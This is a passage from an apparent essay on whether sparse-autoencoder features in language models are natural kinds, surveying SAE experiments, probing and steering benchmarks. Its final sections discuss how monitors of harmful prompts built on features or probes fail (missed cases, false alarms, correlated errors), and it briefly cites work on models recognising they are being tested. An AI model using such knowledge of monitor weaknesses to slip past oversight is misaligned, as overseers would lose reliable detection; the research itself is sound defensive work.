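An experiment by Anthropic shows why these explanations need evidence. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of text and rate from 0 to 10 how relevant each was to concepts such as brain science and transit infrastructure. Latents that the team had earlier labelled with these concepts didn't fire at all on most of the snippets where the concept was present, even when the rating was very high. For example, a passage about why nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue scored 10 for brain science,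 but the brain-science latent didn't fire anywhere in it.

Other latents fired in some of the cases this one missed, including a latent that often fired close to the word "brain". But the team couldn't account for every clear case with a combination of latents it understood. These results are preliminary and come from one model, and Anthropic compares them to findings shared at a lab meeting. "Another latent took over" is a good explanation only when somebody has found the other latent, or at least shown that the model's activations still carry the information and that later layers use it. Otherwise, the cases where the latent doesn't fire count against the claim that it picks out a kind matching its label.

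A stricter test comes from Boyd's condition that a sharper boundary would make the category less useful. For a proposed feature, we can construct sharper categories and check whether any of them predicts and explains as well as the cluster does. If one does, the feature isn't a homeostatic property cluster kind.

One sharper category for Arabic script consists of the tokens on which the latent's activation is above 5. This category is purer, but it leaves out real Arabic text with weaker activations. The cutoff is also arbitrary, like an exact date for the origin of tigers, because the model responds in nearly the same way to activations of 4.9 and 5.1.

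The other, more serious rival is the Unicode definition, which is exact and includes the "al-" tokens that the main latent misses. Bricken and colleagues measured how well it matches the latent's activity, but not whether it predicts the companions and output effects on new text as well as the whole cluster does. If the definition did, the best-studied example of a feature would have an exact definition and would fail Boyd's condition. So the view makes a risky prediction even about a case that seems to support it.

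The test works only if researchers write down the property family, the circuit and the purpose of the category before they look at the results. They should also test combinations that ought to fail, for example by choosing four unrelated latents at random, treating them as one feature and supplying whatever conditional properties are needed. If these artificial combinations pass about as often as real candidates, the criteria are too loose.

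The table gives the verdict on each case, assuming that the evidence supports the usual explanation of how it arises.

| Case | How it arises | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weak activation on unrelated text | Interference from another feature | Not a member |
| Weak activation on text that fits the label | Low intensity or weak evidence | Member |
| Trigger present, but almost no output effect | Context outweighs the feature | Member with some properties missing |
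| Feature added by a researcher | Only the later weights do their usual work | Member with part of the mechanism missing |
| Broad latent that splits | Clusters within clusters, and a larger dictionary | Kinds at both levels, if each has its own sustaining mechanism |
| Absorption | Sparsity penalty | Member that the latent misses, if later layers still use the information |
| Circle or curve | Values that vary continuously | One kind, if the same weights handle every position |
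| One concept in several languages or media | Separate routes lead to shared activity | One kind, if the same later weights read it |
| Neuron with unrelated triggers | Several circuits share a part | No single kind |
| Neuron whose triggers the network can't tell apart | Too few neurons to separate them | One kind with a mixed trigger |
| Latent silent on clear cases, with no substitute found | Unknown | Evidence against a kind that matches the label |

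## Could features be atoms with exact definitions instead?

The cluster view accounts for untidy cases by allowing a feature to be present even when some of its properties are missing. On a rival view, these cases arise because sparse autoencoders imperfectly recover a fixed set of exact features from which the network builds its activations. A single property would then determine whether a feature is present, just as the number of protons determines which element an atom is, so features could be natural kinds but not homeostatic clusters.

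### A unique set of atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the most developed version of this view. Their postulate is that every input $x$ has an exactly linear representation, with directions $a_i$ and strengths $z_i(x)$:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

The strength $z_i(x)$ is never negative, and at most $K$ of the $M$ strengths are above zero on any input. $M$ can be larger than the number of dimensions, as in superposition. The directions must be distinct enough that no combination of up to $2K$ of them comes close to cancelling out. Subtracting one description with $K$ features from another leaves at most $2K$ features, so under this condition two different descriptions never produce the same activations.

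Peng and colleagues then prove a limited form of uniqueness for the atoms. Suppose another dictionary meets the same condition on its directions and reproduces every $f(x)$ exactly. It must allow at least $K$ features per input. If it has fewer than $M$ directions, it must use at least $2K$ of them on some input. If it has $M$ directions and uses $K$ per input, it is the same dictionary in a different order. The theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that use $K$ or more features at a time, so the atoms are unique only among dictionaries that are small and use few features per input.

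One illustration is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree with no sidewalk, which takes "sidewalktree" plus a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would work better.

The example works because trees sometimes occur without sidewalks. The theorem needs a much stronger assumption of this sort, called *K-richness*. Every set of $K$ features must sometimes be active together, at strengths too varied to fit into finitely many lower-dimensional slices. For example, if $K$ is 2 and we plot the strengths of two features against each other, finitely many lines through the origin must not be enough to cover all the points. No finite collection of texts satisfies this, since we can draw a line from the origin through each point, so the assumption is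 an idealisation.

A more serious problem is that many combinations never occur, such as India without Asia. Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for such hierarchies, but it recovers only the inputs on which each feature is active. If feature $j$ is active only when feature $i$ is, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

Both sides use two features, which are active on the same inputs, but the second feature has a different direction on each side. So even if the theory is right, "India" could be active on an exact set of inputs without having one exact direction.

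### What a small dictionary should find

Nobody knows $M$, and any real dictionary is probably much smaller. The theory's *recovery principle* concerns what such a dictionary should contain. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. A good dictionary with $m$ latents will contain a close match for atom $i$ if

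$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. The proof assumes that the dictionary allows the right number of active latents and that no atom always comes with another.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $1/i^2$, a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many atoms. Peng and colleagues recovered far more than the guaranteed number in simulations. But the theorem doesn't imply any particular percentage for real models, so its predictions are qualitative:

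- Many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
- Large enough dictionaries should contain both general features and their more specific children, even if medium-sized ones lose the general features.

### Tests on two embedding models

The team tested these predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that software can search for similar texts. These models don't generate text, so there is no next-token prediction on which to measure a feature's effect, and the tests cover only directions and triggers.

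They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on embeddings of about 90 million texts. Two latents could match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In each comparison, the team matched as many pairs as possible, allowing each latent only one partner. A latent counted as persistent if it had a partner in every larger SAE.

| Latents in dictionary | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in a same-size dictionary with another random seed, Gemini |
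|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 persisted, which is impressive because each needed a match in five larger dictionaries. A smaller share persisted from dictionaries of 32,768, even though the test involved only two comparisons. Much of that loss may be unrelated to size, since only 54.5% of these latents had a match when the team changed just the random seed.

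A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for a theory of exact features. It is far above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so two latents that both match a third can be perpendicular to each other.

To test the second prediction, the team trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents had matches across collections. For principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, the match rate was at most 15% and usually about 1%. One collection contained all the data in the other four, which may have raised some of these rates.

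The third test used categories with known members: words that start with particular letters, cities in particular countries and continents, and groups of species. At every level, the best single latent for a category was, on average, most accurate in the two largest dictionaries. Some general latents disappeared as the dictionaries grew, then came back. In Gemini, the latent for words starting with "a" detected 96% of words starting with "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24% in the dictionary of 2,048 latents and 95% in the largest.

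But the largest dictionaries could also use 128 latents at a time, compared with 32 for the small ones. When the team allowed 128 for every size, the dip disappeared, so the loss seems to have come from too strict a limit on active latents. This supports the claim that tools create some of the untidiness, but weakens the evidence that size alone brings general features back.

### Are the latents in large dictionaries compounds?

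In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) had reached a less hopeful conclusion. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They used two methods to test whether SAEs find such a set.

The first, *stitching*, adds latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a new latent reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it increases the error, it duplicates something already there, and the researchers swap it for its nearest equivalents. In GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary was noticeably worse at reconstructing activations where it fired.

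This shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, which the atomic theory also predicts. The second method challenges that theory more. Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, which breaks down the directions of another SAE's latents instead of a model's activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents to describe 49,152 latents, and used about four for each. The meta-SAE broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany and less obvious ones such as words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

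The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2. Leask and colleagues concluded that large dictionaries often contain compound latents. To explain why, they describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two per picture. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one per picture, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

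This example doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, because its data aren't as rich as the theorem requires. Red and blue never occur together, and if every blue square activates both features at the same strengths, those strengths lie on a single line. If blueness and squareness varied in strength independently, one "blue square" latent couldn't reproduce every case exactly. Language probably contains both kinds of case, so the theorem may apply to only some groups of features.

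Peng and colleagues also think some latents are compounds, which they call *molecules*, but they expect them mainly in dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. In their 4,096-latent dictionary, one latent responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy franchise, and they describe it as a mixture of separate latents in their largest dictionary. They treat the large dictionary's latents as approximate atoms and build the small one's latents from them, while Leask and colleagues do roughly the reverse. Being able to write one set of directions as sums of another doesn't show which set the model uses.

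An atomic theorist could reasonably reply that sparsity may have forced large dictionaries to form compounds, since the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 as Leask and colleagues increased their GPT-2 dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. But Peng and colleagues report that their latents for prefixes starting with "a" had a median cosine similarity of 0.144 with each other in the dictionary of 32,768 latents and only 0.008 in the largest, which could use twice as many latents at a time. Compounds that shared an "a" component should have had more similar directions.

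The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Some of the remaining variance could come from a component specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

If a model had one set of atoms and SAEs found it reliably, SAEs with different random starting weights should learn mostly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of 32,768 latents were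 shared for one layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,072 for Llama 3 8B.

Many of the unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest available partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. A single run therefore misses features that people can understand. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features a model uses.

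Their result is compatible with atoms, because each run could find a different selection of them. The recovery principle implies that runs should share the common atoms. Paulo and Belrose found that runs usually shared the latents that fired most often, but that many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, using 96 seeds. They recorded how often each latent reappeared, again at a cosine of 0.7. About 52% were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. The other 38% fell in between, so the latents don't divide neatly into two groups.

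Removing the stable latents damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents fire less often. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but it levelled off near 8%. The stable latents reflect something the model learned, because they almost vanished in a GPT-2 with random weights, even though many latents there still had convincing labels.

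Few of the unstable latents reappeared individually, but together those from one run covered much the same region of activation space as those from another, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs use different axes for the same region. They illustrated this with artificial data containing 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

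All 100 features were defined exactly, so an unstable latent doesn't prove that a feature is inexact. But Peng and colleagues' postulate rules out 20 directions in a plane, because any three of them can cancel out. If real unstable latents arise in the same way, the atomic theory fails in those regions even if it holds elsewhere. The real regions have many more dimensions than a plane, though. By one measure, the unstable latents occupied about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising.

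### Does everything a network knows have a feature?

Atoms might exist without explaining everything a network does. The *strong feature hypothesis* is that directions carry all the information a network computes with, and that each direction has one meaning people can understand on its own. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely. Some researchers have hoped to make models safe by checking every item in such a catalogue.

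Finding many meaningful directions doesn't establish either claim. For example, a network might use a variable to count how many times it has repeated a step. This variable could be an exact atom, but we couldn't understand it from the text that activates it, because its meaning depends on the procedure it belongs to. It's also unclear which concepts are simple enough to be atoms. Even for a seemingly simple concept like "dog", we would have to decide whether "greyhound" is a separate atom or a variation on it.

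A network might also represent something without having a direction that stands for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this *tacit* representation. A chess program may move knights legally because of how many of its parts work together, although none of them contains the rule. It may also choose one move over another after a deep search without storing the reason as a separate item.

Tacit knowledge is a problem for the strong hypothesis but not for the cluster account, which allows for abilities that involve no feature. The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues is intermediate between the two. Its atoms need not be meaningful to people, but every representation must be an exact sum of them.

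### Findings that separate atoms from clusters

Most of the experiments fit both views. If fixed weights write a feature in much the same direction each time, dictionaries of different sizes, trained on different texts, should find that direction whether or not it defines the feature. Under both views, small dictionaries can miss features and strict sparsity can merge them. Differences between seeds could mean that each run finds only some of the atoms, or that there are several useful ways to group the same occasions.

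The reconstruction error is more informative, because the postulate is an exact equation. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues compared left between 10% and 17% of the variance unexplained. If the unexplained part consists of rare atoms, the error should keep falling as dictionaries grow and use more latents at once. In Leask and colleagues' experiments, the error fell by 58% between the smallest and largest GPT-2 dictionaries, but the last doubling in size reduced it by only about 6%. Their dictionaries all used nearly the same number of latents at once, so we can't infer from this where the error would level off in a less restricted series.

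Hoang found that few latents have consistent effects on the output across contexts, but this is weaker evidence against features being atoms than it may seem. Chlorine has an exact definition even though it reacts differently with different substances. Someone who thinks features are atoms can likewise say that only a feature's direction and the inputs that activate it are exact.

The two views disagree most clearly about cases where the trigger produces its usual effect while the usual direction is inactive. On the cluster view, such a case can belong to the kind if enough of the same circuit is active, but it can't if the direction's activity defines the feature. The "al-" tokens that activated a different Arabic-script latent are possible examples, though the dictionary may have split one atom between two latents. Tests on embedding models can't settle the question, but researchers could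 take a direction that reappears across many seeds and sizes, remove it from a text model's activations, and check whether the trigger still changes the output in the usual way. The results would favour an atom if the effect always disappeared, and a cluster if it often survived through other directions written by the same circuit.

### Could a network contain both?

Magnus's examples suggest a compromise, since the world contains both exact kinds, such as electrons, and clusters, such as tigers. A network might likewise have exact features for spelling and clusters for subjects such as food.

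The labels suggest that unstable latents are closer to exact features and stable ones closer to clusters, so reproducibility is a poor test of exactness. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Stable latents more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broad groups of meanings. Most such groups of meanings have no sharp boundary, whereas a word either contains a given substring or doesn't.

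The word-prefix latents are better candidates for exact features, but they are also imperfect. In the largest Gemini dictionary, the latent for "ab" detected 75% of words starting with those letters, while the general latent for "a" detected between 93% and 100% of the words in the four groups the team examined. The choice of categories may also favour the atomic view, because first letters and countries have clear definitions before anyone looks inside a model.

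Subjects such as food look more like clusters. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents in the same dictionary, including chains from food to potatoes to hash browns. Their theorem about hierarchies assumes that the general feature is active whenever the specific one is, but to find pairs in the real dictionary, they required this only about 70% of the time. The gaps could be SAE errors, as the atomic theory implies, or "food" could be a category whose members usually, but not always, share the same internal activity.

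It is plausible that some features are atoms and others are clusters, but this view is too easy to defend if we call every tidy feature an atom and every untidy one a cluster after seeing the results. Researchers would have to predict which kind a feature is before testing it. For the letter "a", they could predict that one direction accounts for the model's use of the first letter in every word. For food, they could predict that no single direction accounts for the model's use of the concept, but that the same circuit links recipes, restaurants and hash browns to similar effects on the output.

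## Does knowing that a feature is active support reliable predictions?

People who rely on features need them to support good predictions, whether features are atoms, clusters or a mixture. On Boyd's accommodation thesis, supporting such predictions would also make a feature a natural kind. People expect a label written from some texts to fit new ones, and they expect to be able to infer something about the model's behaviour from a feature's activity. They also expect both inferences to hold in untested settings, such as another language.

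### From a label to new text

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited tests in SAEBench, including the standard test of labels, in which one language model labels randomly chosen latents and another uses the labels to predict when those latents will fire on new text. For a widely used SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 over five runs.

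A test can give repeatable scores and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked several other tests against artificial data with known features, but couldn't check this one because artificial features have no meaning in ordinary language. Heap and colleagues found similar scores for random networks, so a high score is evidence that the label predicts the latent's activity, but not that the model uses the latent.

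The figure is lower when researchers start from a concept and look for a latent that matches it. On 113 sets of labelled text, classifiers that used a single latent from the same SAE averaged 76.3% accuracy, and classifiers that used five averaged 80.0%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the first starts from latents the SAE learned and the second from concepts people chose.

Tests of a latent's label are more demanding when they include near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses examples where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. Two language models each write descriptions and test the other's.

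Labels can partly carry over to new datasets. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) studied three embedding models used for medical search. For all three, labels written from one dataset partly predicted which latents would fire on five others. Predictions based on the labels also tended to assign higher probabilities to the latents that fired most strongly. But these models don't write text, so the result covers only what makes latents fire.

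### Latents compared with simple probes

If latents match the concepts that a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should work well even with poor training data or unfamiliar text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. Their main results come from Gemma-2-9B. They compared ordinary probes, which used the model's full activation vector at the last token, with SAE probes, which used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They scored both by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example.

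To imitate a practitioner's choice, the team picked the best method for each task on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options, and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were the best choice on validation data for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. Including them also gave no meaningful average improvement when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class as rare as 5%. When the team flipped some of the training labels at random, SAE probes did not beat ordinary probes in a direct comparison.

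The researchers tested the probes for eight tasks on altered text, for example by changing its language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary probes generally did better than SAE probes. To find out why, the researchers took three of the weak SAE probes, had one language model label each probe's eight latents, and had another rank the labels by relevance. The probe for the phrase "living room" included a latent for scientific materials. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUC by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another, so some of the failures came from latents unrelated to the concept. The third result is unclear, because the paper reports a rise of 0.077 after pruning but concludes that the probe needed all eight latents.

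Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in 2025 on a task closer to safety monitoring. SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training data. Partly because of this result, the team deprioritized fundamental SAE research.

Some findings are more favourable to SAEs. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that SAE features generalised better to unfamiliar images than the original embeddings. One suggested explanation is that training the SAEs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, made the later classification easier. Goodfire argues that most evaluations have used clean labels and text similar to the training data, so they may underestimate how well SAEs work in real use. This criticism applies less to Kantamneni and colleagues,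 who tested noisy labels and altered text, although their eight altered tasks are a small sample.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that ordinary probes, like SAEs, fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In one toy example with three variables, the training data paired the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Even an SAE trained with the correct answers couldn't reconstruct the missing pair. Sparse coding, which searches for a short description of each input instead of computing one in a single step, recovered all the variables. So a latent can miss a feature in an unfamiliar combination even though the activations still contain the information.

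Researchers disagree about how much these failures count against SAEs. In a discussion of the DeepMind report, Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't specific to SAEs. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the report, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, either because they were poor or because harmful intent isn't a true concept.

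### From activity to behaviour

Correlations can be enough to predict what a model will do when a feature is active, but they are a poor guide to what it would do if someone changed the feature. Guo and colleagues used correlations to estimate how much a small push along a latent's direction would change the score of an answer. The typical effect calculated from gradients was only 2.8–4.6% of that estimate, depending on the model, and the gradients matched the effects of real small pushes almost exactly.

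Gradients still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all latents when the change was as large as the latent's highest observed activity. At five times that size, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. Mueller and colleagues steered at that strength, which is another reason to treat their results with caution.

Steering benchmarks test whether a label predicts the effect of amplifying a latent. In AxBench, introduced by Wu and colleagues in 2025, a model has to follow an instruction such as "Write a poem" while researchers steer it towards a concept such as baseball. A language model rates the result 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

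$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a fluent text about baseball scores zero if it ignores the instruction. Wu and colleagues found that simple methods steered better than SAEs and that prompting worked best.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that poor choices of latents and labels caused much of this failure. They labelled latents using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their posts by topic. A latent matched a tag if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and was rarely active in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a test of their effect on the model's output, and chose a steering strength for each latent separately.

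With labels from several of the forums, steering Gemma-2-9B came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. Steering did worse than prompting overall but nearly matched it at getting the concept into the text. Choosing latents without testing their effect on the output lowered performance only modestly, so latents chosen mainly because they matched a topic in text usually promoted that topic too.

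Jørgensen and Hansen's result is compatible with the findings of Guo and colleagues. Jørgensen and Hansen selected unusually good matches between latents and topics, then checked whether strong amplification produced text on a broad topic, whereas Guo and colleagues measured the size of the effect on a particular answer. A close match between a latent and a topic may be good evidence that the latent promotes the topic, but poor evidence of how strongly it does so.

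Researchers with suitable examples can also steer a model without an SAE. One simple method is to average the difference in activations between paired texts with and without a behaviour, which gives a single direction that researchers can add to the activations. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares this method with SAE latents. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites work by Anthropic on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods. He uses the example to argue that researchers should judge their methods on measurable tasks connected to safety.

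The tests can give misleading results. Jørgensen and Hansen found that AxBench's judge had given a concept score of zero to some texts on the right topic or a closely related one. Chanin found worse problems with two SAEBench tests that remove latents and measure whether the change affects only the intended concept. When these tests removed 500 latents, scores fell as the SAEs were trained further, which would imply that training made them worse.

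### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues explain many disappointing predictions as inferences from the wrong kind of evidence. They use Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates questions about correlations, interventions and what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher one. Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful prompts:

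| Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlation:** Does a pattern of activity go with refusal? | We can predict refusal from this layer | Whether the model uses the pattern |
| **Intervention:** Does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the usual mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of prompt |
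| **Counterfactual:** Would different activity have made the model refuse this prompt? | The change would have worked in this case | Whether it would work on other prompts |

A good label score is evidence only of correlation. Successful steering shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but the model may not use that direction when it isn't being steered. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported.

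Even the right kind of evidence can fail to carry over to a new setting. If every positive text in the training data is about food, a classifier can't separate sentiment from topic, and it may fail on positive texts about music. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that SAE probes fail on altered text because the training text didn't vary enough to determine which features should generalise.

How precisely researchers need to identify a model's variables depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that recovering the variables in a mixed form may be enough for classification, provided a straight boundary still separates the classes. For steering, researchers may need to know which group of directions carries the concept, and for editing a specific fact, they may need the individual variables. A method can therefore be precise enough for monitoring but not for editing.

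Boyd's account suggests where to look for the missing variation. If we know a feature's circuit, we know which changes to test, such as switching to a language that activates the feature through a different pathway.

### Wrong label, poor latent or no kind

A prediction can fail for at least three reasons. The label may be wrong, the latent may be a poor sample of a real feature, or there may be no kind for the label to name. For example, a commenter on the DeepMind report imagined a latent for "schmarmful intent", which correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as people define it. A probe based on this latent could fail on new text even if the latent matched the model's own concept perfectly. A human concept may also combine several features. Chanin suggests that a model might represent "the letter L" as "capital L or lowercase l". Neither feature would then match the whole concept.

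The AxBench replies give some evidence about which explanation applies. Latents that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones, even with their original Neuronpedia labels. The choice of latents therefore made a difference, so bad labels can't fully explain the earlier results.

An experiment on harmful intent could distinguish between the explanations more directly. Researchers would collect prompts from several sources, such as plain questions, role-play and other languages, and hold out some sources for testing. For each prompt, they would record whether people judge it harmful, whether the model refuses it and how active the latent is. They could then run three tests.

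1. **The label.** *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test that needs no label. A judge sees several passages that activate the latent to a similar degree, along with one that activates only other latents, and has to find the odd one out. If the judge succeeds but the label predicts activity badly, the label is probably wrong. The same is likely if the latent predicts the model's refusals better than people's judgements of harm.
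2. **The latent.** The researchers train an ordinary probe on the full activations and test it on the reserved sources. If it works where the latent fails, the activations carry information that the latent misses. If removing the probe's direction also changes how often the model refuses, the model uses that information, and the latent is a poor sample of the feature.
3. **The kind.** The researchers trace how the model gets from prompt to refusal in each source. As with a concept shared by several languages, a common circuit would support one kind, and separate circuits would suggest several.

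If the researchers find no shared circuit in the third test, that would be evidence against a single kind, but not decisive evidence, because they might have missed the circuit. They could check the procedure by running it on the Arabic-script latent and on random groups of latents.

### Advice for monitoring

Suppose a company wants to use a feature to detect harmful requests. It only needs the feature's activity to indicate harmful intent in the prompts it receives, so correlational evidence is enough if it comes from similar prompts. If the company has good labelled examples, the results so far suggest that an ordinary probe would work better than one or a few latents.

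Latents may be more useful when nobody can collect examples that separate two explanations. Marks describes a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies but has learned to rely on gender. Researchers can remove latents whose labels mention gender, even without data labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words also worked well on this task, so this result is weaker evidence for the method than it first seemed. Marks thinks latents could help with harder cases, such as telling whether a model gives the answer it represents as true or the answer it predicts a person would believe.

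Harmful prompts are probably rare, which makes even an accurate monitor hard to use. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of these and flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 prompts, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. AUC doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common harmful prompts are. The company should measure precision and recall at a realistic rate of harmful prompts.

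On the cluster account, no single property has to be present every time, so the company should monitor several, such as a probe's output, the activity of companion latents and the later components that the feature normally affects. This further advice is an untested inference from the theory. Two detectors that each miss 20% of harmful prompts would together miss only 4% if their errors were independent, but the real figure would probably be higher because both read activations from the same model.

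The company also shouldn't treat an inactive latent as evidence that a prompt is safe, since latents often fail to activate on clear cases. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety. When detectors give different results, someone should examine the prompt, because it may be an unusual member of the kind or the start of a change in the text.

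On the cluster account, the weights sustain the feature, so the company should repeat its tests whenever it retrains the model. It should also repeat them when users start writing in new languages or formats, since the same weights may then respond to different triggers. To see whether the extra work is worthwhile, it could compare the combined monitor with a plain probe on new sources of text, with both set to produce the same number of false alarms. If the combined monitor caught no more harmful requests than the probe, the company would have little practical reason to prefer it, even if harmful intent were an HPC kind.
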